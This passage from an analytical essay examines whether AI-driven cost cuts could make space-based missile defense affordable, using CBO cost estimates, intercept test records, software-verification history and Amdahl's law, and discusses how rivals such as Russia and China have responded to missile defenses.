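A convincing decoy takes up a few kilograms of the attacker's payload, and the defender has to use at least one more kill vehicle on it. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's added cost divided by the attacker's, and a ratio above one favors the attacker. It covers only the cost of the next missile, so it excludes what the defender has already spent on radars, command centers and development.

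The ratio became a test for new missile defenses in American policy in 1985. On 20 February that year Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, gave a speech in Philadelphia titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Nitze said that new defenses had to be feasible, able to survive an attack on themselves, and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense had to cost less than adding offense. If they failed, he said, "we are not about to deploy them." Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, describes this as a clever political move, because Nitze wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons and had found conditions that ambitious defenses could not meet and their supporters could not credibly oppose.

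Nitze's test is reasonable whatever his motive, because a defense that fails it gives a rival good reason to build more missiles. In 1990 Canavan and Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles would pass this test and proposed a trial constellation of 100 interceptors for $1 billion. But their argument depended on counting hits on missiles that had already released most of their warheads.

### What the attacker has to add

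In the boost phase, the attacker pays for each additional missile. A missile with ten warheads is still only one target, which favors the defender, but the defender also has to treat an unarmed rocket as a target if it looks like an ICBM from orbit. In midcourse, the defender has to pay to intercept every warhead and every decoy that it cannot rule out.

Nobody publishes a reliable price for one more Chinese or North Korean ICBM. The closest substitute is an American ground-based interceptor, which is also a large rocket kept in a silo. CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* (CBO is the Congressional Budget Office) put the cost of a new site with 20 silos and interceptors at about $4 billion, plus $80 million a year to operate. Over 20 years, that comes to:

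($4 billion + 20 × $80 million) ÷ 20 = $280 million per interceptor

This figure is probably too high for the attacker's missile. It includes the cost of opening a new site, at American prices, and an expensive kill vehicle, though it leaves out a nuclear warhead. A cheaper missile would make all the ratios below worse for the defender.

If the missile and the interceptor cost the same, the midcourse ratio is the number of interceptors the defender uses per missile. Firing four at a single warhead gives a ratio of 4. If the missile also releases ten convincing decoys, the defender must fire four interceptors at each of 11 objects, and the ratio rises to 44. If each interceptor carried 24 small kill vehicles at no extra cost, the ratio would fall to 1.8. A classifier that safely ruled out five of the decoys would then lower it to 1.

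So a midcourse defense could come close to breaking even without much cheaper rockets, provided that the small kill vehicles worked and the decoys were few or poor. But if the attacker added a hundred good balloon decoys to one warhead, the defense would have 101 objects to shoot at. With four shots at each, the cost ratio would be about 17, even with 24 kill vehicles on each interceptor.

### Seventy-four billion dollars per missile

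For boost-phase defense from space, the defender also has to pay for all the interceptors that are too far from the launch to reach the missile in time. In May 2026, CBO estimated that carrying out President Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars, including $743 billion for space-based interceptors.

The space layer would have 7,800 satellites, enough to take two shots at each of ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time, according to the estimate quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. The satellites would cost an average of $22 million each and last about five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year and build roughly 30,000 in all. Ground-based interceptors can last 20 years or more, and crews can repair and upgrade them.

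Without the space layer, the system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). That would still pay for three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each, four with 48 smaller ones, and 35 regional sites. Some of the weapons at the regional sites would also defend against cruise missiles. CBO expects a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm even the complete system.

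Dividing the cost of the space layer by the size of the salvo gives:

$743 billion ÷ 10 = about $74 billion per missile

This is an average, and the cost-exchange ratio needs the cost of the next missile. But the number of satellites rises roughly in proportion to the salvo, so an eleventh missile would require about 780 more, bought four times over 20 years:

780 × 4 × $22 million = about $69 billion

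The two figures are close because the space layer has few fixed costs. With the average figure and a missile cost of $280 million, the ratio is about 265 to 1.

### What the ratio leaves out

The $74 billion applies only to an extra missile that increases the largest salvo the constellation must stop from one area. Any other extra missile costs the defender almost nothing. If North Korea launched ten missiles and a country on the far side of the world launched ten more, different satellites could deal with each group. Different satellites could also deal with missiles from one place if the launches were far enough apart in time for fresh interceptors to move overhead.

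A successful first strike would also improve the ratio. If it destroyed nine out of ten missiles before launch, the rival would have to spend $2.8 billion on ten missiles to be left with one more, and the ratio would fall from 265 to about 27. The attacking country would need more weapons to hit the extra missiles, but at these prices that would hardly change the result. This helps Pimpale's case considerably, because he wants the shield only for the missiles that survive such a strike. The ratio would not improve for missiles on an undetected submarine, because they would all survive and could all launch from the same place.

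Other omitted factors favor the attacker. An unarmed rocket might draw interceptors as well as a real ICBM. Rocket Lab charges $7.8 million to launch Electron, a small rocket that Pimpale uses as a stand-in for an interceptor's booster. A dummy would have to imitate the exhaust plume of a larger missile, but if it cost $28 million, a tenth of the price of a real ICBM, the ratio would be about 2,650. CBO's estimate also does not appear to include the cost of protecting the satellites from anti-satellite weapons, which might be far cheaper than the interceptors they destroy.

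The ratio also doesn't measure what the defense is worth. A government might gladly pay $74 billion to save a city, but the money would only stop one more missile in a salvo, and the rival could add another missile for much less.

### Harrison's model and the price of a satellite

Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has built a public cost model, the Defense Futures Simulator. He invites critics to enter their own numbers (Erwin 2025, *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock*). His estimates for Golden Dome range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, and most of the difference comes from the space-based interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

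In Harrison's model, about $1 trillion over 20 years would buy enough space-based interceptors to stop five missiles in the boost phase, 50 warheads in midcourse and 50 hypersonic weapons, which glide and maneuver through the upper atmosphere. It would also buy nearly 150 satellites for warning and tracking, and various ground-based defenses. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) reports that he allows 950 satellites for each enemy missile. CBO's estimate of 780 is somewhat more optimistic, since those satellites would provide two shots instead of one.

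Harrison concludes that space-based interceptors "do not scale" and would rather spend the money on ground-based interceptors, which he says do. But both scale in the same way, since twice as many missiles require about twice as many interceptors. They differ in how many interceptors each extra missile requires, which is hundreds in orbit but perhaps four on the ground, or a few dozen if the missile carries good decoys. Harrison is right that building prototypes will not change the orbital mechanics, but it could show what a satellite really costs, which greatly affects the cost of stopping each extra missile from space.

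Guetlein told Congress that outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems. Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate* reports that CBO's price for an interceptor was too high for the program's targets, and that Guetlein is pressing companies for cheaper designs. In March he named AI and directed energy among the technologies he would need to "drive down that cost per kill". AI could lower that cost without making hardware cheaper if it reduced the number of wasted shots.

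Past prices give Guetlein only weak support. Stein and colleagues collected them and converted most to 2026 dollars:

| Item | Price | Built? |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Pebbles interceptor | $1.3–3.5 million | No |
| Booz Allen's Brilliant Swarms satellite | Under $12 million | No |
| SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor | About $30 million | Yes |
| Kill vehicle of a ground-based interceptor | About $60 million | Yes |
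| Clementine, a 1994 lunar probe using Brilliant Pebbles technology | $91 million | Yes |
| NFIRE, a 2007 missile-tracking satellite | $113–118 million | Yes |

The only items cheaper than CBO's $22 million satellite are ones that have never been built. The comparison is a little unfair to the items that were built, because the United States made most of them in small numbers and the two spacecraft did more than an interceptor would. But it suggests that CBO already assumed a good deal of improvement when it estimated its price.

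Stein and colleagues deliberately used the lowest price, $1.3 million, in their own model, and consider it unlikely that anyone will achieve it. They estimate the cost of buying the satellites and replacing a fifth of them each year. If the defender buys the whole constellation four times in 20 years, as in CBO's estimate, their figures for a 4 km/s interceptor fired 30 seconds after launch work out as follows:

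| Salvo | Satellites per missile | 20-year cost per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 34 Russian Sarmats, with 100 extra seconds after burnout | 78 | $1.3 billion |
| 110 Chinese silo missiles that burn for 190 seconds | 248 | $4.3 billion |
| 4 North Korean missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 1,412 | $24 billion |

The Sarmat, a heavy liquid-fuel missile, looks cheap to stop only because the model counts a hit even if the missile has already released many of its warheads. The Chinese case is the most useful, with a ratio of about 15 even when the price is based on what Stein and colleagues call a best case for the defender, with one shot per missile and interceptors that reach full speed instantly.

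If China then fitted those silos with missiles that burn for 100 seconds, the interceptor's flight time would fall from 160 seconds to 70. Its reach, including the radius of the silo field, would shrink from 665 km to 305 km. The number of satellites needed per missile would rise by:

(665 ÷ 305)² = about 4.8 times

Faster-burning missiles could therefore cancel a nearly fivefold fall in the price of the defender's satellites.

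### What cheaper launch has already done

Launch prices have already fallen about as far as Pimpale expects hardware prices to fall. In May 2025 CBO updated two studies, from 2004 and 2012, of constellations with 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors. C4ISRNET (2025) reports that launch costs had fallen by 90 percent since those studies. But total costs fell by only 35 to 39 percent, from $264 billion to $161 billion for the cheapest constellation and from $831 billion to $542 billion for the most expensive. Launch had been about 40 percent of the original totals, so even free launch would have cut them by only about 40 percent.

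Launch is now less than 10 percent of the cost of those constellations. In the 2026 study, at $500 per kilogram, launch is less than 5 percent. Even if reusable rockets reached the $100 per kilogram that Pimpale hopes for, CBO's $74 billion would hardly change.

The launch price matters more if the satellites are cheap. At the commercial price of about $4,200 per kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon 9, launching one of Stein and colleagues' 715 kg satellites costs about $3 million, more than twice as much as the satellite. At $500 per kilogram, their estimate of the up-front cost for the Chinese silo field would fall from $118 billion to about $45 billion. Competition alone might bring some of that saving, because a Falcon 9 launch reportedly costs SpaceX as little as $857 per kilogram. However, the military has paid about 50 percent more than commercial customers.

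Faster decisions could nearly halve the cost of a constellation of space-based interceptors. At today's launch prices, a comparison by the Arms Control Association estimates that a constellation allowing 30 seconds for a decision needs 2,000 interceptors and costs $542 billion over 20 years. With no decision time, it needs 1,000 and costs $278 billion. Software that safely removed those 30 seconds would therefore save $264 billion.

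### Where a tenfold saving would have to come from

The history of launch prices gives reason to doubt that AI could cut costs tenfold by automating one part of the work. Pimpale's best evidence is the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which build and launch rockets. By Pimpale's figures, these companies spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration (including finance, legal work and sales), and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production and launches.

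Suppose AI did all the research and administration for nothing, which is more than Pimpale claims. Production would still cost as much as before, so total costs would fall by a factor of:

1 ÷ 0.51 = about 2

1 ÷ 0.31 = about 3.2

For the total cost to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to fall threefold at one company and fivefold at the other. They could fall somewhat because, as Pimpale points out, production includes office work such as quality control and the engineering of tests and factories. If that work were half of production costs and AI also did it for free, the total cost would fall between fourfold and sixfold. The rest of the production cost is for materials, components, and the technicians who weld, assemble and launch the rockets.

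Components are the best hope for larger savings, because suppliers pass on their own research and administration costs in their prices. If many components are like Pimpale's star tracker, whose parts account for only a small share of its price, the savings could add up along the whole supply chain.

But mass production would bring much of this saving even without AI. If a component costs $100 million to develop, that adds $100,000 to the price of each unit when the maker sells 1,000, but only $1,000 when it sells 100,000. At the higher volume, even if AI made development free, it would save only $1,000 a unit. Pimpale expects both mass production and AI to reduce the price of an interceptor, but both would do so partly by cutting the development cost per unit, so multiplying the two savings would count some of the same saving twice.

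The accounts probably also overstate the possible saving because young rocket companies spend heavily on designing their next rocket, which is not part of the cost of building the current one. Pimpale acknowledges this about Rocket Lab, whose cost per Electron launch was $5.7 million in 2024. He expects AI to make it possible to build a comparable interceptor booster for $1 million to $2 million. That would reduce the cost by a factor of roughly three to six rather than ten, which seems more believable.

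### Bringing the ratio down to one

Any change in the ratio depends on how far each side's costs fall:

new ratio = old ratio × (attacker's cost reduction ÷ defender's cost reduction)

Starting from CBO's figures and the $280 million missile, the possibilities are:

| Change in costs | Defender, per missile | Attacker, per missile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $74 billion | $280 million | 265 |
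| Defender's fall threefold | $25 billion | $280 million | 88 |
| Defender's fall tenfold | $7.4 billion | $280 million | 27 |
| Both fall tenfold, except the attacker's silo | $7.4 billion | $47 million | 158 |
| Both fall tenfold | $7.4 billion | $28 million | 265 |
| Defender's fall 265-fold | $280 million | $280 million | 1 |

The defender's costs would have to fall 265-fold to break even if the attacker's stayed the same, and no reduction would be enough if both sides' costs fell equally. The fourth row keeps the attacker's silo at Pimpale's American price of $21 million, since he expects AI to reduce construction costs only a little. Even if both sides had the same AI, the defender's cost disadvantage would therefore shrink slightly, unless the attacker put its new missiles on trucks instead of in silos.

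A 265-fold fall sounds hopeless, but Pimpale's own prices come surprisingly close. He hopes to put a 1,000 kg interceptor in orbit for $200,000, including launch, which is 110 times cheaper than CBO's $22 million. For each additional missile, the defender would have to buy 780 of these four times:

780 × 4 × $200,000 = $624 million

The ratio would be about 2.2, far better than his own assumption of 10,000 interceptors per missile implies. Against the Chinese silo field in Stein and colleagues' model, which needs 248 satellites per missile, the cost would be just under $200 million and the ratio 0.7. The defender would have the cost advantage until China adapted. Shorter-burning missiles would raise the ratio to about 3.4, and allowing two shots at each missile would double it again.

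Reaching a ratio of one with CBO's constellation would require satellites that cost no more than about $90,000 each in orbit ($280 million ÷ 3,120). Launching a 1,000 kg satellite at $100 per kilogram would cost $100,000, which exceeds that limit even if the satellite itself were free. A 570 kg satellite, about the lightest that improved kill vehicles and instant decisions would allow in Wright's calculations, would cost $57,000 to launch, leaving $33,000 for an interceptor with a rocket motor, infrared sensors, thrusters and shielding. AI-driven research therefore has to reduce the number and weight of the satellites as well as their price, while the rival can improve its missiles.

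### Winning at a bad ratio

A rich country can defend against a poor rival even if stopping one more missile costs more than adding one. The outcome then depends on whether each side can afford the next step. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, so the United States could keep building at a cost ratio that would be ruinous against a rival with an economy the size of its own.

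North Korea has an estimated 50 nuclear weapons. If it could launch 50 missiles together, stopping them during boost would cost about $3.7 trillion over 20 years at CBO's prices. That is $186 billion a year, or close to a quarter of an $800 billion defense budget. A tenfold saving would cut that to less than $19 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford even though the ratio would still be 27. A threefold saving, which looks more realistic from AI engineering alone, would leave $62 billion a year, a heavy but not impossible price for protection against one small country.

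Mass production might provide some of the missing savings. An article in The Space Review argues that orders covering several years would let companies spread the cost of factories, tools and training over a known number of units. As a rough illustration, if each doubling of total output cut the unit cost by 15 percent, going from 1,000 satellites to 100,000 would cut it about threefold:

0.85^6.64 = about 0.34

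CBO's $22 million is already an average over roughly 30,000 satellites, however, so its estimate may include part of this gain.

AI might also make the defender much richer. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* grants that a massive increase in industrial output could in theory make defense possible, though it lists scale and cost among the main obstacles. If the defender's economy grew tenfold and its rival's did not, a cost ratio of 27 would be no harder to afford than a ratio of 2.7 is now. Like Pimpale's argument about prices, this argument holds only while the benefits of AI stay mostly in one country.

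China is the hardest case for this reply, because it has a large economy and a strong AI industry. Even if the United States achieved the full tenfold saving and China achieved none, China could add 100 missiles to a salvo for $28 billion over 20 years, or $1.4 billion a year. The United States would have to spend another $37 billion a year to stop them.

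## Testing, fielding and the rival's time to respond

A missile defense that the United States could afford would still have to work the first time a rival attacked and be ready before the rival found a way around it. These requirements conflict because the tests that would justify trust in a new defense take years and are hard to hide.

### Twenty intercept tests

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which protects the continental United States, destroyed its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests between 1999 and the end of 2023, by the American Physical Society's count. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives a higher rate, 12 hits in 19 attempts up to August 2021. The agency's hits include a 2006 test in which the kill vehicle struck only a glancing blow. Michael Gilmore, as head of the Pentagon's testing office, scored that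 test as "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The agency also seems to count twice a 2019 test in which it fired two interceptors at one missile. The first destroyed the warhead, and the second then hit another object.

The intercept tests took place under favorable conditions. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists every test up to 2019, and all ten clear successes followed daytime launches. The one interceptor that took off well after dark, in December 2002, failed because its kill vehicle never separated from the booster. The American Physical Society reports that the agency timed every successful test so that the target would be sunlit against a dark background. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several attacking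 missiles at once. According to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*, the target in the most recent test, in December 2023, was an intermediate-range missile with countermeasures, but the public does not know what they were.

The causes of the nine failures matter for the argument about AI:

| Cause | Tests |
|---|---|
| Kill vehicle did not separate from the booster | 3 |
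| Interceptor did not leave the ground | 2 |
| Guidance or sensor fault | 2 |
| Cooling of the infrared sensor failed | 1 |
| Glancing blow | 1 |

Decoys caused none of these failures. One interceptor stayed in its silo because of misconfigured software, and another because a support arm did not retract. Careful engineering can prevent faults like these, and AI that checked every drawing and line of code might well catch more of them. The last four tests, from 2014 onward, all succeeded, so the engineers have probably fixed many of these faults already.

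But four successes prove little. An interceptor that worked only 47 percent of the time would still pass four tests in a row about once in 20 tries. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor works at least 90 percent of the time, testers would need 29 successes without a failure:

0.9^29 = about 0.047

The American Physical Society puts the cost of each test at $200 million to $300 million, so 29 tests would cost roughly $6 billion to $9 billion. At the past rate of 20 tests in 25 years, they would take about 36 years. The Navy fires its Trident II missile about five times a year, and 29 tests at that rate would take about six years. The result would apply only to the conditions tested.

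Cheaper interceptors would make frequent testing easier to afford, which supports Pimpale's argument. But testing also requires targets, ships to collect the data, and trained crews. In December 2024 the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because the agency lacked the resources to carry out future flights, according to the office's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. The agency has since found money for one new test ship and part of a second, but does not expect them to be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

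Managers may also prefer easy tests, because a public failure is embarrassing and the Missile Defense Agency regards successful tests as a way to discourage other countries from building missiles. But Lieutenant General Gibson of Golden Dome told a conference in August 2026 that his office wanted to learn "where failure is", and promised larger and more complex tests over the next year, DefenseScoop reported.

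Simulation could fill some of the gaps, and AI is an obvious tool for it. The agency was developing a detailed simulation of the whole missile defense system but stopped funding it in fiscal 2024. DOT&E maintains that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. AI might build such a simulation quickly and run millions of battles on it, but the Pentagon would still need data from realistic flight tests to check that the simulated interceptors behaved like real ones. DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that rivals develop new missiles faster than the agency develops targets and models to represent them.

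### Software that nobody can try in real use

In 1985 the Pentagon appointed the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Parnas had helped develop software for a Navy attack aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general, according to The New York Times (1985). He resigned on 28 June, soon after the panel's first meeting, and submitted eight short essays explaining why. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could trust the software that would run the missile shield.

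His argument begins with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will almost certainly hold 15, so a few tests cover many cases. A program may work for 10 targets and for 20 but fail for 15, because a single wrong instruction can change everything that follows. A large program also has far more possible states than anyone could test. In practice, large programs become reliable through use, as people run into errors and fix them.

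A missile shield's first real use would be a nuclear attack that lasted less than an hour, with no time for repairs. Its programmers would also have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, how many there would be, or which of the shield's own sensors would survive. In December 1985, Parnas told a congressional committee that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

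A later failure illustrates his point. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to fire at it. The battery's software made a small rounding error in measuring time. After the battery had run continuously for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, and the radar looked for the Scud more than half a kilometer from where it was. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and restart it each time. Israeli crews had noticed the problem two weeks before the attack. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after it, and because the war was a conventional one, the army could fix the program and carry on.

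One of Parnas's critics, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. He added that he did not know about the sensors or weapons. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused SDI's critics of speaking beyond their competence to help a political cause. He was right that Parnas had not proved such verification impossible in principle, but Parnas's claim was about what engineers could do in practice.

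The Pentagon's panel, the Eastport Study Group, continued without Parnas. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the software was feasible if the Pentagon designed the whole system around it. The panel wanted a loose network whose parts could work mostly on their own, instead of one tightly coordinated program. Brilliant Pebbles later took this idea further by letting each interceptor choose its own target. Engineers can test an independent interceptor by itself, and an error in one need not disable the rest. But if every interceptor runs the same program, they may all make the same mistake.

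The dispute continued for years. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in May 1988 that software errors had a significant chance of causing the whole defense to fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected that finding.

Supporters of missile defense can also fairly point out that governments rely on nuclear missiles that have never been tested in a nuclear war, but deterrence can tolerate more failures than defense can. A retaliatory force could still destroy dozens of cities if half of it failed, while a shield that failed to the same degree would not prevent the country's destruction.

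### What a machine-checked proof covers

Programmers can now rule out some errors that testing would miss by writing a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program should do, and proving that the program always meets it. A second, much simpler program checks every step of the proof. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years.

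Estimates in the 1980s put the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative at up to ten million lines. At the rate of seL4, proving all of it correct would have taken:

(10,000,000 ÷ 8,700) × 20 = about 23,000 person-years

AI could change this figure more than almost any other in missile defense. Writing proofs is slow, skilled work done on a computer, and the checker rejects any mistake, so it matters little whether a person or a machine writes them. Generous and colleagues expect AI to be best at this kind of problem, where answers are hard to find but easy to check. A proof could show that the program never misses a deadline, never assigns two interceptors to a target that needs one, and never lets an intruder take control through a known type of flaw. Protection from intruders would be especially useful because DOT&E reports that nobody has rigorously tested the whole American system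 against realistic cyberattacks.

AI therefore weakens the part of Parnas's argument that concerns programmers' mistakes, but it affects the rest much less. One of his eight essays dealt with proofs, and the difficulty he saw there remains, because a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. An attempted proof would have exposed the rounding error in the Patriot's software if the specification had required accurate tracking after 100 hours. But the designers assumed a restart every few hours, and a proof based on that assumption could have succeeded without preventing the soldiers' deaths.

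Wrong assumptions about an enemy are harder to find than wrong assumptions about one's own crews. A team could prove that a kill vehicle always steers toward the object its classifier rates most likely to be a warhead, but the proof would not show whether the classifier was right. Proofs cover the classifier least, though it is the part of the software that depends most on AI, because nobody can write an exact mathematical description of how every warhead and decoy will look to a sensor. The lack of such a description is also the reason for using machine learning.

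Designers could look for wrong assumptions by having one AI system attack the simulated shield while another defends it. This would probably reveal tactics that no human planner had thought of, and it would be much better than testing against a fixed list of threats. But the attacking system could only use weapons and physical effects that someone had put into the simulation.

Combat can provide some of the missing experience. DOT&E found the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of recent combat very useful for improving software and deciding what to test next. That combat involved shorter-range missiles, so the analysis helps more with coordinating radars and launchers than with recognizing an ICBM's warhead in space.

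### A motor 18 months late

Little of the work of building an interceptor happens on a computer, as the Next Generation Interceptor shows. The United States is building it to strengthen its ground-based defense. The Missile Defense Agency had already tried to replace the old interceptor's kill vehicle, but gave up in August 2019 after technical problems and a tripling of the cost. In April 2024 it chose Lockheed Martin to build a completely new interceptor. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reported that the competing companies had offered to deliver the first ones by late summer 2027, a year ahead of schedule.

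In the spring of 2025, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, told Congress that the first interceptors would be at least 18 months late, according to Defense News' *Reduced funding slows MDA's hypersonic interceptor development* (2025). The main cause was the new solid-fuel motor, which he had considered the program's greatest risk. Trimble, in *MDA Admits To 18-Month Delay For MIRV-Killing Interceptor Program*, also mentions supply chain disruption. Novelly reports that Collins told lawmakers that problems with the sensors and the device that measures the interceptor's motion were appearing as the program moved into manufacturing.

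The agency brought in another supplier to reduce the risk of further delay. In August 2026 Lockheed announced that the second-stage motor's case had completed a burst test and that the motor had fired successfully on the ground. The company expects to pass its main design review by the end of 2026 and to field the interceptor by 2030.

AI could have helped with some of this by suggesting a better shape for the propellant, predicting where the case would be weakest, or using test data to find the cause of a fault. But workers still have to pour the propellant into the case, let it harden, inspect it for cracks and fire the motor. If the motor fails, they have to make another. Better predictions would reduce the number of failed firings, which may be AI's most valuable contribution here. An engineer would still be rash to put a new motor into service based only on a computer's prediction that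 it would work.

Some delays come from funding and management rather than design or physics. The agency chose a single contractor a year and a half early for budget reasons. A lack of money delayed another weapon, the Glide Phase Interceptor, from 2032 to 2035, but Congress then provided an extra $475 million, which reversed much of the delay (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track*). GAO found in 2026 that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver new technology quickly, partly because it puts weapons on a fast schedule before their technology is ready.

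### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a share *p* of the time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose an interceptor takes six years to develop. Design, analysis and programming take 30 months, and making parts, firing motors, flying tests and starting production take the other 42. (The split is only an illustration.) If AI made the work on computers ten times faster, *p* would be 30 ÷ 72, or 0.417:

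1 ÷ (0.583 + 0.0417) = 1.6

The program would take 45 months instead of 72. If AI did the same work instantly, the program would still take 42 months, so almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. Without AI, a motor problem could add 18 months, with six for redesign and 12 for making and firing new motors. AI would cut that delay to just under 13 months, and the interceptor would be ready after about 58 months instead of 90.

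A saving of more than two and a half years is large, but much of any further saving would have to come from building and testing hardware faster. Halving the 42 months of physical work would save 21 months, nearly as much as the 27 saved by making design ten times faster. A government could spend more to achieve part of this, by testing several motors at once and building factories before the design was final. The Next Generation Interceptor's managers planned to overlap design and production to save time. However, a late test may then reveal a flaw in hundreds of interceptors already built.

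Pimpale accepts this limit and cites Amdahl's law. But the limit weakens his reply to the problem of countermeasures, which is that the leading country would "iterate much faster" than its rival. He is probably right about new software, but his own argument suggests that the advantage would be modest for new motors and kill vehicles.

### What a rival could do in the meantime

Pimpale's constellation of 100,000 interceptors would weigh 100,000 tonnes. If each rocket carried 100 tonnes, launching it in three years would take nearly one flight a day. Other countries track satellites closely and would know something unusual was happening long before the constellation was finished.

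A government might disguise its interceptors as space data centers, as Pimpale suggests an attacker might do with nuclear weapons in orbit. But it would have to test the interceptors against real missiles, and other countries' sensors could detect the tests. If it skipped the tests to keep the secret, it would be relying on untested interceptors for its survival.

At first, a rival could respond without building anything. It could keep more submarines at sea, send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and prepare to fire its silo missiles on warning of an attack. These steps would take days or weeks and leave many more weapons for the shield to stop. They would also make an accidental war more likely, because warning systems have produced false alarms before.

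Over the following months, a country with spare warheads could put more of them on its existing missiles, which would give a midcourse defense more targets. Moric considers attacks of up to 6,000 warheads, partly because Russia has retired warheads it has not dismantled. Building more missiles would take longer. Moric estimates from historical data that an ICBM costs Russia or China $42 million, including its silo and maintenance, so a hundred more would cost $4.2 billion. The rival could also work on decoys, faster-burning motors and weapons to shoot down the interceptors.

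It could also choose weapons that a shield against ICBMs would miss:

| Weapon | How it avoids the shield | Drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Glide vehicle on a large rocket | Spends most of its flight in the upper atmosphere and can turn | The rocket still has a boost phase |
| Warhead in partial orbit | Can approach from the south, away from most of the large radars | The rocket still has a boost phase |
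| Cruise missile | Stays low in the atmosphere | Slow, and ordinary air defenses can shoot it down |
| Short-range missile from a ship | Arrives within minutes on a low path | The ship has to get close |
| Undersea drone | Never leaves the water | Takes days and can threaten only coasts |

Orbital interceptors could still attack the first two weapons while their rockets burned, so those two would do more to defeat a midcourse defense than a boost-phase one. The undersea drone avoids both kinds of defense. At 100 km/h, it would need more than three days to cross 8,000 km of ocean, which makes it nearly useless for a surprise attack. But speed matters little for retaliation. A government that is sure a drone will eventually destroy its ports has almost as much reason not to attack as one that is sure a missile will destroy them in half an hour.

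The United States could build defenses against these weapons too, and Golden Dome's original order covers missiles of every kind. But each kind needs its own sensors, interceptors and years of testing. In the spring of 2025, Collins said the only American defense against maneuvering hypersonic weapons was on Navy ships, which can attack them near the end of their flight. The Glide Phase Interceptor is meant to intercept them earlier, but even Congress's original deadline for it was the end of 2032.

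### What Russia and China have done

Russia has already built, or says it has built, several of these weapons. In a speech on 1 March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented a new heavy ICBM, the Avangard glide vehicle, the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon nuclear-powered undersea drone. He said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the missile defenses that followed. Russia declared Avangard operational in December 2019, and in October 2025 Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon.

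Putin's explanation conveniently blamed the United States for Russia's new weapons, and Russia had to replace its aging heavy missiles anyway. But it is hard to see why a country with hundreds of ordinary ICBMs would want a nuclear-powered torpedo or a cruise missile of almost unlimited range unless it feared that a future missile defense might stop the ICBMs. Today's 44 American interceptors could not stop a Russian attack, so Russia appears to have been responding to what the United States might build later.

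China's motives are less clear. In 2021 commercial satellite images revealed that it was building large fields of missile silos in its northern and western deserts. The Pentagon later reported that China had completed at least 300 silos by the end of 2022. In the summer of 2021, China also tested a glide vehicle that traveled most of the way around the world on a partial orbit. Beijing described the flight as a routine spacecraft test. It says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. In a joint statement with Russia in May 2025, it called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing.

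The American Physical Society thinks the silos could be meant to make an American first strike harder, and notes that planned American interceptors would outnumber the Chinese missiles expected to survive such a strike. James Miller, a former US under secretary of defense, warned in 2019 that plans to use the Navy's interceptors to defend American territory would lead China to enlarge its arsenal substantially. The silos were discovered two years later, which fits his warning. But even without missile defense, China would have had reason to build silos in response to more accurate American weapons or to match the other great powers.

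Russia took about 17 years after the treaty ended to put its first glide vehicle into service, and Burevestnik took longer still, so a country that waited for weapons like these might be too late. China dug more than 300 silos in about three years, using familiar technology. Pimpale thinks the leader would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. A rival that started digging silos at the first sign of a shield might therefore finish in time, unless the leader needed only about two years.

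### How long an AI lead lasts

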